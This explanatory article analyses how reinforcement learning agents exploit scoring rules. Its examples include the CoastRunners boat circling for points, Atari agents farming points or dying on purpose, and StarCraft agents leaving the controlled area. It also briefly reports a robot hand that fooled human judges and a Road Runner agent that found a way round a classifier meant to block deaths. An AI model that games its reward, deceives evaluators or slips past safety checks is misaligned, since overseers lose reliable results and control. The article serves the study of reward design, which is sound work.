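# Game-playing reinforcement learning agents that exploit scoring rules and emulator bugs

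## What does a game-playing agent maximise, and where can that differ from winning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Researchers often test it on video games, which take little computing power to simulate, can run faster than real time and in many cases already keep a score. In most of this work the reward is the change in that score. Training therefore makes the agent better at raising the score, but it makes the agent better at the game only to the extent that a higher score reflects better play. In a fair number of games it does not, and agents have circled the same few targets, thrown away lives and triggered bugs because doing so earned points. A score exploit is behaviour of this kind, which raises the score without achieving the game's stated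 objective.

### The basic terms, in a game of Breakout

Breakout is a game for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of coloured bricks. Destroying a brick earns points that depend on its colour, according to the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the standard software for Atari experiments.

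An episode is one play of the game, from the reset until the agent loses its last ball or reaches a time limit. At every step the agent receives the screen image and picks an action: left, right, fire or nothing. The reward for the step is the change in score, so it is usually zero, but it is 4 when the ball breaks a four-point brick. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns images into actions or action probabilities.

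The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Most learning methods count later rewards for less, by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 1, all points count equally, but when it is lower, earlier points are worth more than later ones. The effect is large even when γ is close to 1. *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Defazio and Graepel, 2014) used γ = 0.993 with 12 decisions per second of play. At that setting, a point 100 steps (about eight seconds) away is worth about half as much as an immediate point, and a point one minute away is worth less than a hundredth as much.

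An invented racing game awards 1,000 points for crossing the finish line, a minute's drive away, and 2 points for hitting a target that reappears every two seconds. Under Defazio and Graepel's settings, the finish is worth about 6.4 discounted points at the start and circling the target for ever is worth about 10.9, so an agent that maximises the discounted return should never finish the race. Without discounting, circling scores more than driving straight to the finish only if the episode can run for more than about 17 minutes. The same scoring rule can therefore favour either behaviour, depending on the discount factor and the time limit.

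Discounting is hard to do without. Defazio and Graepel had convergence problems when they left it out, and got poor results with γ above 0.9999 or between 0.5 and 0.9. Researchers therefore tend to train agents on the discounted sum of rewards but report the plain score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that Atari agents generally score better when trained this way. They also warn that the score is an imperfect sign of progress, since in some games an agent can maximise it by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignoring what a human would take to be the point of the game. This is unlikely in Breakout, where the agent scores by clearing bricks, which is also the aim of the game.

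### Three ways to learn from a score

The deep Q-network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) learns to predict returns. Its input is the last four screen images, shrunk and in greyscale. Four are needed because a single frame of Breakout shows the ball's position but not its direction (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For each available action, the network predicts the discounted return from taking that action and playing as well as possible from then on. The agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction and sometimes a random one; the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames of training. Each experience (images, action, reward, next images) goes into a memory of the most recent million frames. At every step the algorithm draws 32 experiences at random and moves each prediction slightly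 towards the reward received plus γ times the best prediction for the next screen. Over many updates, the value of a broken brick spreads back to the paddle movements that led to it. The value of any other source of points spreads in the same way, and a random action is enough to discover one.

In its simplest form, a policy-gradient method leaves out the predictions and adjusts the policy directly. The network gives each action a probability, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. After an episode, the algorithm changes the weights to make the actions taken more probable in proportion to the return that followed. Good and bad moves in the same episode share the credit, so the algorithm needs many episodes to tell them apart. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho et al., 2017) shows that the noise in the gradient estimate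 grows almost linearly with the number of steps in an episode. Discounting reduces the noise but biases the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects.

Evolution strategies put the randomness in the network's weights instead of in its actions. The algorithm of Salimans and colleagues makes many copies of the network, adds a different random perturbation to the weights of each, and lets every copy play a whole episode. It then moves the original weights towards the perturbations that scored well:

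θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the weights, εᵢ the i-th perturbation, Fᵢ the return of the copy with that perturbation, n the number of copies, σ the size of the perturbations and α the learning rate. In practice, Salimans and colleagues replaced the returns with their ranks so that one extreme return could not dominate an update. The method needs no discount factor and uses only the total points from an episode, not when they were scored. After an hour of training, it beat A3C, a widely used policy-gradient method that had trained for a day, on 23 Atari games and lost to it on 28.

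None of the three procedures contains a term for winning, so clearing the wall or finishing the race can influence the weights only through the score.

### From cartridge to reward

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which dates from 2013, is the standard software for training agents on Atari 2600 games. It builds on Stella, an emulator, which is a program that imitates the console so that the original game code runs on a personal computer. Over 500 games came out for the original console, on cartridges of read-only memory. Farebrother and Castro (2024) recount in *CALE* how emulators later let enthusiasts keep playing without the original hardware.

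At each step, the agent sends one of 18 actions, which cover the joystick positions with and without the fire button. Stella passes the action to the game program as if it came from a real joystick and runs the program forward. This changes the screen and the console's working memory, which holds only 128 bytes. Separate code, the score reader, then reads the game's score from memory and subtracts the previous score to get the reward. The game program itself doesn't calculate rewards, so someone has to write a score reader for each game. Defazio and Graepel point out that the developers must find both the score and the condition that ends an episode before the ALE can support a game.

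In Gym Retro, a later OpenAI library that does the same job for other consoles, such a reader can be defined in a short file. The example in its *Game Integration* guide, for a shooting game called Airstriker, has three entries, which give the memory addresses of the score (four bytes), the lives (two bytes) and the game-over flag (two bytes). A wrong address or number format would send the agent false rewards while the game ran normally on screen.

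Score, lives and game over are separate signals, and researchers choose how to use each. The ALE has reported the number of remaining lives since version 0.5.0. Some research groups end a training episode as soon as the agent loses a life, so a death forfeits all further points in that episode. Others end it only at game over, so a death forfeits only the points the agent might have scored with that life. Machado and colleagues recommend using game over alone, partly because the lives signal is extra information about the particular game, and the Farama Foundation's *FAQ* repeats the advice. After game over, the ALE stops the emulation until it receives its own reset command, which is distinct from the console's reset switch. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* explain that a player could otherwise restart some games by pressing buttons, and that others restart by themselves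 after a while.

The console draws 60 frames a second, and an agent that chose a new action for each one would play with what Defazio and Graepel describe as an inhuman jitter. Most set-ups therefore use frame skipping, in which the emulator repeats each action for four or five frames before the agent chooses again. Running the emulator takes far less computation than running the network, so choosing only once every k frames lets the agent play roughly k times as many games in the same time. It also changes the problem, because the agent can no longer time a button press to the exact frame. According to Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, the current recommended version repeats each action for four frames and adds sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action and make memorised button sequences less reliable.

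### Gym and Universe

OpenAI released Gym in April 2016 to give such environments a common interface. The agent's program sends an action and gets back an observation, a reward and a flag that shows whether the episode has ended, whether the environment is an Atari game, a board game or a simulated robot. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) also sets out a rule that every change to an environment gets a new version number, because scores from before and after a change are not comparable. Gym had no maintainers by late 2020, and in early 2021 OpenAI handed it to the group that became the Farama Foundation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes Gym's successor.

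Universe, which followed in December 2016, let an agent operate a remote desktop through screen pixels, keyboard and mouse, so in principle any program could become a training environment. The first release included 1,000 small browser games built in Flash. Each stored its score differently, so OpenAI could not read scores from memory as with Atari games. It trained a neural network to read the digits off the screen instead. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announcement states that only 100 of the games had a reward function at launch. OpenAI later dropped Universe in favour of Gym Retro.

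### Why researchers took the score as it was

Without the built-in score, researchers would have to write a reward for every game by hand. That is slow, and others may suspect them of writing the reward to suit their own algorithm. Machado and colleagues count among the chief merits of Atari games that an independent party developed them, which keeps out the experimenter's bias. A ready-made score also made it possible to test how well one algorithm works across different games. Mnih and colleagues ran the same network with the same settings on seven games and gave it no game-specific information.

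Defazio and Graepel thought that most Atari scores could serve as rewards "without issue". This is reasonable for comparing algorithms on the same score, but too generous as a claim about what the score measures, because the designers wrote their scoring rules for people, who can see from the title screen and the manual that the aim of a race is to finish. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, that a game that teaches humans well may not necessarily give a learning algorithm a useful signal. Researchers therefore often add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping, which means the reward is no longer independent of the researchers.

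### Where an exploit can lie

The chain from game to reward has several links, and a score exploit can depend on a weakness in any of four places.

Even when a game works as its designers wrote it, its scoring rule may give the highest score to play that does not pursue the stated objective. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition on NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet and return to the surface, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points, which a patient human could also do.

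With a bug in the game program, by contrast, the code does something its programmers did not intend, and the emulator reproduces the mistake faithfully. Mnih and colleagues mention that networks from an earlier evolutionary method exploited "design flaws" in several Atari games after repeated training from identical starts. These flaws could include bad scoring rules as well as bugs.

Faults in the emulator or the score reader are in the research software, so a player using the original console and cartridge would never encounter them. In a close parallel, agents in the strategy game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area where the research software controlled their units. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle well, and the agents received the reward.

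Finally, the weakness may lie in a reward that researchers added. In the same StarCraft project, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their shields. Some shields regenerate, so the agents learned to leave those units alive, wait for their shields to recover and damage the shields again.

Two checks help identify the source of a mismatch between reward and winning. If the same button presses give the same score on a real console, the emulator and the score reader are not at fault. If the score on the screen differs from the sum of the rewards, the source is probably the score reader or something the researchers added, such as a shaping reward. Maintainers can correct a score reader and researchers can delete a shaping reward, but a scoring rule or a bug on an Atari cartridge is part of the game, so removing it means testing agents on a different game.

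Dharna and colleagues use a coarser division, into exploits of the reward and exploits of the environment. They class the agent that circled for points in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, as exploiting the reward, and the StarCraft agents that left the control area as exploiting the environment. They call the line between the two "necessarily fuzzy", and in their own examples the category depends partly on how the problem was fixed. The StarCraft team changed how the software handled the boundary of the control area. Dharna and colleagues write that the case would have counted as an exploit of the reward if the team had instead penalised the agents for leaving. A faulty score reader is the hardest case to classify, because the agent receives the wrong number, which suggests a reward problem, but the scoring rule is sound and the remedy is to fix a software bug.

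## Why did the boat in CoastRunners circle instead of finishing the race?

CoastRunners is a browser game in which the player steers a speedboat round a course against other boats. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably in front, and the games portal JoriGames gives the same goal on its *Coast Runners* page. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress round the course. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on this score, and the agent drove in circles instead of racing.

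### What OpenAI reported

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the case in OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games, assuming that a higher score would mean a better race. The position of the targets made that assumption false. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its average score was still 20% higher than that of human players.

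The timing took some skill because Universe ran its games in real time, so a boat kept moving while the network computed the next action. In another Universe game, slither.io, OpenAI measured a delay of about 80 milliseconds between event and response over a local network, and about 150 over the public internet. An agent with such a delay has to steer based on where the boat will be when the action takes effect.

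OpenAI also wrote that circling scored more than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way. This is a stronger claim than the 20% figure because it concerns the maximum score for a normal race, not the scores of a particular group of players. Human players trying to win would have skipped targets off the fastest route. OpenAI gave no figure for the maximum to support its claim.

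OpenAI did not publish the learning algorithm, the number of training runs, the length of an episode, the raw scores, or how many people played and how well they knew the game. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether every run ended in the lagoon or only one did. Universe came with a starter agent that used the policy-gradient method A3C, and OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning worked on several Flash racing games once it had normalised the rewards, but it did not link either to CoastRunners. Later accounts add no new evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, which classes the case as a failure of specification, lists OpenAI's post as its only report.

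The behaviour is easy to believe because OpenAI repeatedly saw it in other games. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) announcement mentions many games in which agents farmed points instead of completing the mission. In two of them, Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, the characters got stuck in endless loops that earned points quickly.

### Could anyone repeat the experiment?

Repeating the experiment exactly is no longer practical. OpenAI replaced Universe with *Gym Retro*, which runs console games, not Flash games, and whose code has been read-only since 29 May 2026. The public Universe code covers only the agent's side of the connection. The games ran on separate servers, inside a Chrome browser with Flash, and OpenAI promised to release the servers' source code later. Adobe discontinued Flash Player in January 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Ruffle (software)* article.

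A partial repeat looks feasible. Ruffle is an open-source program that imitates Flash Player, and the games site Kongregate uses it to run its old games, according to its *What is Ruffle?* page. For a time Ruffle could not run games written in ActionScript 3, the newer version of Flash's programming language, but Rock Paper Shotgun's *You Have To Burn The Rope and more classic Flash games* reports that support has begun to arrive. TASVideos, a site for speedruns made with software tools, gives instructions for using Ruffle with a program that precisely controls a game's input.

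With such a set-up, a researcher could script one boat to circle the lagoon and another to race, then compare the scores. This would test the claim about the scoring rule without machine learning. The researcher would first need to find the right version and course, since JoriGames advertises nine circuits and OpenAI did not name the one it used. The researcher still could not check the 20% figure, because nobody can recover the human scores behind it.

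### When is circling worth more than finishing?

An example with invented numbers can show what the choice depends on. Suppose a boat can circle the lagoon every T = 60 steps, hitting n = 3 targets worth r = 20 points each on every circuit. Driving the course normally takes D = 900 steps and earns B = 1,200 points, which for simplicity all arrive at the finish, where the episode ends. At ten steps per second, a circuit takes six seconds and the race takes 90.

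If all points count equally and the episode lasts H steps, circling earns about

(H/T) · n·r

With a three-minute limit (H = 1,800), the boat completes 30 circuits and earns 1,800 points, 600 more than it would get for finishing.

With a discount factor γ below 1 and no time limit, each circuit is worth γ^T times as much as the one before it. Counting the first circuit's points immediately, the total is

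n·r + γ^T·n·r + γ^(2T)·n·r + … = n·r / (1 − γ^T)

and the finish is worth γ^D·B. At γ = 0.999, circling is worth about 1,030 and finishing about 488. The table shows which changes, made one at a time, would reverse the preference.

| Change | All points equal, 1,800-step limit | γ = 0.999, no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Circling wins, 1,800 to 1,200 | Circling wins, 1,030 to 488 |
| Targets reappear more slowly | Finishing wins if a circuit takes more than about 90 steps | Finishing wins if a circuit takes more than about 131 steps |
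| Shorter episode | Finishing wins if the limit is between 900 and 1,200 steps | Circling wins even with a 900-step limit, 611 to 488 |
| Larger total for finishing | Finishing wins above 1,800 points | Finishing wins above about 2,530 points |

Discounting makes the race look worse in this example partly because all its points arrive at the end. In CoastRunners, the boat earns points by hitting targets along the way. If the 1,200 points came evenly over the 90 seconds, the race would be worth about 790 at γ = 0.999. Circling for ever would still be worth more, but the race would be worth more than circling if the time limit were below about 1,460 steps.

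A boat can also circle first and finish later. With equal points and the 1,800-step limit, it could earn 900 points by spending 900 steps in the lagoon and then another 1,200 by racing, assuming that the lagoon is close to the start. The total of 2,100 is more than it would earn by only circling or only racing. Raising the finishing bonus does not remove this option, because the boat can collect the same bonus at the last moment. A large bonus therefore makes the boat finish eventually but does not make it hurry. Circling earns an average of one point per step, so the designer could make the boat hurry by subtracting more than that for each step, or by letting it score each target only once.

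*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. It warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish, whereas a one-time bonus cannot accumulate, though it may still change which route an agent prefers.

The layout of the course matters as much as the point values because it determines how many targets the boat can reach and how long a circuit takes. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the course had lacked a lagoon. The arithmetic makes this plausible for this lagoon, but nobody has tested it, and a different layout could contain a different loop.

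A toy version of the problem exists in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes its rules. The boat moves one tile at a time round a square track and loses 1 point per step. Four of the track's eight tiles carry arrows, and entering one in the direction of its arrow earns 3 points. A separate score, which the agent never receives, measures net progress round the track. A boat that goes round properly reaches an arrow on every second step, so its net rewards alternate between +2 and −1. A boat that steps on and off a single arrow tile gets the same sequence of rewards while making no progress. Both behaviors earn the same total reward under any discount factor or time limit, so an agent that learns only from the reward has no reason to prefer racing.

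### A bonus that cannot make a loop pay

One natural fix is to reward the boat for getting closer to the finish, but it could still learn to circle if there were no penalty for moving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture by Toryn Klassen (2016), describes a 1998 bicycle simulation by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

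In Klassen's example, an agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and a researcher trying to help adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so every trip there and back gains a point. Without discounting or a time limit, going back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal.

A mathematical condition that rules this out comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s of the game. For a boat, the potential could be minus the remaining distance to the finish. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

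F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, with no discounting, the potential rises by 3 with each step forward. A step back loses those 3 points, so a step forward and back loses 2 points overall, the same as without the bonus.

The general argument adds up the discounted bonuses along a path of L steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^L·Φ(s_L) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the potentials at the two ends remain. A loop ends where it began, so without discounting, its total bonus is zero.

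With discounting, a single loop yields (γ^L − 1)Φ(s₀), a small positive amount if the potential is negative, but this gives the boat no reason to keep circling. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the boat starts at a potential of −900 and makes 60-step loops at γ = 0.999. The first loop earns a bonus of about 52. Repeating it forever multiplies this by 1/(1 − γ^60) and gives exactly 900. A boat that drives to the finish, where the potential is 0, also gets a total bonus of 900. Because all policies receive the same total from the same starting state, the bonus cannot change which of them is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, against the common shorthand that loops earn no shaping reward, that single moves in a loop may earn some but no policy can raise its return by looping.

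*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) quantifies the difference for an agent that navigates a grid with γ = 0.99. If only increases in potential counted, moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells for ever could be worth about 2.0. The full potential-based bonus, which also subtracts decreases, gives at most about 0.06 per cycle. From the starting cell, it totals 1 whether the episode ends at the goal or with the agent's death.

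The result depends on how episodes end. Two boats' totals can differ, and the bonus can influence the choice between them, if the potential is not zero at the finish or if a time limit cuts the boats off at different potentials. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward can make an inferior policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment in advance.

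The guarantee would not have rescued the CoastRunners agent. A potential-based bonus on top of the game's score preserves whatever policy was best before, and if circling was best under the score, circling would remain best. OpenAI would first have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing. It could then have added a potential-based bonus for progress to make the finish easier to learn. (Many car-racing researchers do reward progress along the track, which has led to other exploits.)

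### Two common errors about the case

CoastRunners does not appear in the Farama Foundation's list of Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), although some accounts describe it as an Atari game. OpenAI wrote that it had used Universe, which offered both Flash games and the ALE's Atari games, so the use of Universe alone does not show which kind CoastRunners was. Dharna and colleagues place the game in the ALE. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, a companion to a textbook chapter on value alignment, correctly names Universe but calls the game "an Atari boat racing game".

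The weakness lay in the scoring rule, because the boat hit real targets and received the points that the game awards for them. No console emulator or ALE score reader was involved, and the ALE's rules about lives and sticky actions did not apply. The network that read scores off the screen could in principle have misread a digit, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it did.

The other error concerns who wrote the reward. The DeepMind post *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses CoastRunners as an example of badly designed reward shaping. According to the post, the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which changed the best policy from racing to circling. But according to OpenAI, the points were the game's own score.

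DeepMind's description is partly apt, since the game's designers presumably placed targets along the route to draw players round it, much as a shaping reward would. But the agent in CoastRunners had no separate reward for finishing, so the points could not have pulled it away from a policy that some earlier reward had favoured. Researchers can delete a bonus they added themselves and return to the original reward, but OpenAI had no original reward to return to.

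Krakovna and colleagues argue that someone who develops learning algorithms can treat an exploit as a good sign, because the agent found a new way to achieve the objective it was given, while someone who wants the intended outcome has to treat it as a failure of the objective. OpenAI's benchmark mixed the two purposes because it used racing games to measure learning algorithms. Circling in the lagoon was a success for the learning algorithm, but anyone who read the high score as good racing would have been wrong.

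### The remedies OpenAI proposed

Besides more careful reward design, OpenAI suggested three ways to avoid such problems. It tested none of them on CoastRunners in the post.

One proposed solution was learning from demonstrations, in which the agent imitates people instead of maximising a reward. Nearly all human players try to complete the course, so an imitator would do the same. But the benefit may not survive further training. In the Universe announcement, OpenAI described demonstrations as a way to give agents sensible starting policies before switching to reinforcement learning on the game's reward. In CoastRunners, that switch would have rewarded the agent for circling in the lagoon again.

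OpenAI also proposed human feedback, such as having people judge whole episodes or share control with the agent, and thought that a very small amount might have stopped the circling. This is plausible because people could see that the boat was on fire and going the wrong way. Judges can be fooled in other tasks, though. A simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

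The third proposal was transfer learning, in which an agent would train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function for a new one. Because the goal of a racing game is typically to finish, the inferred reward might prioritize finishing over the quirks of one game's scoring.

OpenAI conceded that all of these methods might have shortcomings, but gave details only for transfer learning. An agent trained on many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly treat leaving the road as minor even where the stakes are higher. If a neural network infers the reward, it may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that cause a network to give badly wrong outputs. The network could then assign a high reward to situations that do not correspond to any sensible goal, and an agent that searches for reward as effectively as the one in CoastRunners might well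 find them.

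## When do Atari agents farm points or throw away lives?

Like CoastRunners, which is not an Atari game, several Atari games reward play that ignores their stated aim. Machado and colleagues warn in general terms about agents stuck in loops of small rewards, while *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) names particular games. It sorts the games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) by how hard they are to explore. In the easy group, an agent can reach a high score by usually taking the action it rates best and sometimes a random one. The paper splits this group by whether such an agent finds a score exploit, and lists eight games where it does: Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham and Up 'n Down.

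They call the table a rough taxonomy, do not use the exploit column directly in their experiments and do not describe the exploit in each game. A game missing from the column may still have an exploit, because they did not divide the hard games in the same way. Q*bert, for example, is among the hard games, and an evolution strategy later learned to bait an enemy there for points. Other researchers have described what the agents do in three of the eight games: Kangaroo, Seaquest and Road Runner.

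### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who must climb ladders from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys hold her joey captive. Monkeys come at her on the way and throw coconuts, and she earns points for punching the monkeys. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) write in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that punching monkeys earns more total reward than climbing to the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. Both their standard neural-network agents and their own unguided agents got fairly high scores without completing the level.

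Delfosse and colleagues then added a reward based on the distance between mother and joey, and the agents that received it completed the level. This shows that the agents could climb, but not that punching earns the most points, since the extra reward may have helped them find a route that was already worth more.

Another experiment supports that second explanation. *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) combined a neural network with logical rules that a language model had written. Under the rules for Kangaroo, the agent walks to a ladder on its own floor and climbs it. The network takes over when a monkey or a coconut is close. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human baseline is 100%, this agent scored 474%, a deep Q-network 98%, and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, 26%. If punching on the bottom floor were the best way to score, an agent with built-in rules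 for climbing should not have beaten the others by so much. Agents that learn without such rules may settle for punching because it earns points immediately, whereas reaching the joey requires climbing several ladders.

Shindo and colleagues also tested the agents on modified versions of Kangaroo and Seaquest without enemies. PPO scored zero in both, while the agent with rules still earned points. PPO may have scored zero because it had only learned to fight, but the results do not prove this, since neural networks often fail on screens that differ from those they were trained on.

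In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) counted rescues separately from the return. In Kangaroo, where the stated task is to reach the joey, the agent with the highest return, 8,155, did so 0.79 times per episode. The earlier BlendRL agent had a lower return but reached the joey 3.48 times per episode.

This happened even though the researchers had changed the training reward to favour rescues, with 20 points for finishing a level and 1 for any other rewarded event. The discount factor may be part of the reason. They used γ = 0.99, at which a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5% of its value, so a 20-point rescue at that distance is worth about as much as one punch now.

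### Shooting sharks in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that has to rescue divers, shoot sharks and enemy submarines, and surface before its oxygen runs out. In the 2024 experiments, PPO agents shot sharks for points and never refilled their oxygen. Shindo and colleagues explain that surfacing without a diver on board brings a negative reward. An agent that has not yet learned to collect divers therefore gets more reward by staying down and shooting until the air runs out, although the death itself earns it nothing.

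The 2026 experiments showed the same split between return and rescues in Seaquest as in Kangaroo, but with the methods reversed. BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers. An agent trained with the newer method rescued all six about once per episode but had a lower return. Each method neglected the objective in one game and pursued it in the other, so the choice of algorithm alone cannot explain the farming.

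### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

The Road Runner is a bird that flees from Wile E. Coyote along a desert road. The player starts with three lives. According to the game description in *OCAtari* (2023), the player scores by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote. The player can lose a life to the coyote, trucks, land mines, cliffs or falling rocks.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that gets itself killed at a precise moment in Level 1. The game then makes it repeat part of the level, where it collects more points than it could on Level 2. This doesn't depend on a fault in the emulator or the ALE, because the cartridge's own program sets both the point values and where play resumes after a death.

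Saunders and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, although a very different one would score higher. Level 2 takes a long time to master, and until then the agent scores less there than by replaying Level 1. They add that a human player would never get stuck like this. A person who does badly on Level 2 expects to improve with practice, but the learning algorithm reinforces whatever scores more at the agent's current skill level.

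The exploit was also hard to suppress. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier on human interventions to block any action about to get the agent killed on Level 1. An early version worked until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote, a position the classifier did not recognise as dangerous.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) also reports that Road Runner agents typically reach superhuman scores with this exploit, which "differs greatly from human play". Its best human demonstration scored 20,200. An agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) scored 43,884 against a human baseline of 6,878, or 654% on the normalised scale. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much of it came from running further and how much from replaying the same stretch of road.

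### When is a life worth spending?

Dying pays if the points it brings exceed the points that the life would otherwise have earned. Let V(s, k) be the number of points an agent can expect from state s onwards with k lives left. If a death earns P points at once and play resumes in state s′, dying is worthwhile when

P + V(s′, k − 1) > V(s, k)

In most games, losing a life leaves the agent no better off, so it gives up the life for nothing. Road Runner is unusual because losing a life can put the agent on a stretch of road where the points are available to collect again.

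As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent with three lives earns 5,000 points on Level 1 but only 500 per life on Level 2. If it plays straight on, it loses all three lives on Level 2 and ends with 5,000 + 3 × 500 = 6,500 points. Now suppose that dying near the end of Level 1 sends it back to a point from which it can collect 3,000 points again. If it dies there twice and then moves on, it ends with 5,000 + 2 × 3,000 + 500 = 11,500 points. Each deliberate death gains 3,000 points and gives up the 500 that life would have earned on Level 2. Once the agent can earn more than 3,000 points per life on Level 2, it does better to stay alive.

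Discounting makes an agent undervalue spare lives. Saunders and colleagues trained their Road Runner agent with γ = 0.99, so a point 1,000 steps away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of a point now. A spare life usually becomes useful only late in the episode, so such an agent gives it almost no weight. In effect, it decides whether to die by comparing how fast it would score over the next few hundred steps either way. It may therefore keep dying even after it plays Level 2 well enough that surviving would give a higher total score.

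A time limit can have a similar effect. If the episode will be cut off before the agent runs out of lives, the spare ones have no value, and the agent can give them up for any gain in score.

An agent can also die often because it has little to lose. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), a deep Q-network practised Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with very few rewards, from positions that humans had reached. It learned to collect nearby rewards, including a key in the first room, but not to avoid monsters. The paper attributes this mostly to the game's lack of negative rewards. Even without a penalty, an agent can learn to avoid death because dying forfeits the rewards it would have earned in that life. But most of the starting positions had no reward nearby, so this agent forfeited almost nothing by dying.

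### What changes if training stops at each lost life?

Researchers can increase the penalty for dying without changing the score by ending the training episode whenever the agent loses a life. The 2015 version of the deep Q-network did this in training, but its test episodes ran for the whole game.

Ending the training episode when a life is lost changes one term in the deep Q-network's learning rule, the prediction for the next screen. The learning target normally includes this prediction, but at the end of an episode it is the reward alone. When episodes run until game over, a death in Road Runner has a high target because the prediction includes the points from replaying a stretch of the level. Ending the episode at the death removes those points from the target, so the agent no longer has a reason to seek the death, even though replaying Level 1 would still raise the final score.

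*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) found that treating the loss of a life as the end of a training episode greatly helped early training and stability, and significantly improved performance in more complex games. The paper explains that in games where almost all rewards are positive, this setting tells the agent to avoid losing a life at all costs. Losing a life can be the best policy in Road Runner, at least for an agent that cannot yet play Level 2, although the paper describes such situations as difficult to imagine.

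A technical drawback, according to the same paper, is that the console does not restart after each life, so the next training episode begins wherever the last one stopped. In Breakout, the better the agent plays one life, the fewer bricks remain for the next. The starting positions therefore depend on the agent's policy, which breaks the usual assumption that they come from a fixed distribution.

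Ending episodes at each lost life can also reduce the score. Bellemare and colleagues trained an agent with an exploration bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, in a version of the ALE with sticky actions. It averaged 1,127 points when episodes ran until game over and 143 when they ended at each lost life. The researchers describe this finding as anecdotal. Without sticky actions, they report the same average, 273.70, under both settings, so the score did not drop there unless one of those figures is a copying error.

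In games that deduct points, ending the episode when the agent dies can reward dying. If an agent expects to lose 50 more points by staying alive, dying now raises its expected future reward from −50 to 0.

Machado and colleagues argue against using the lives signal because it is game-specific information and, in their view, of questionable benefit. They admit, though, that agents often struggle to learn the value of a life when episodes end only at game over. Leaving the signal out is reasonable for a benchmark of general learning ability, but it means an agent that scores more by dying in Road Runner will still be rewarded for it.

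### Why might an agent do nothing?

An agent may score best by doing nothing when its actions can lose points. In Pitfall, an explorer runs through a jungle looking for treasure and loses points on obstacles. The treasures are far apart, so an agent that moves at random meets many obstacles before it finds any treasure. Standing still scores zero, which is better than a negative total. In Tennis, an agent can similarly avoid losing points if it is serving and can delay the serve, because nobody wins a point until the ball is in play.

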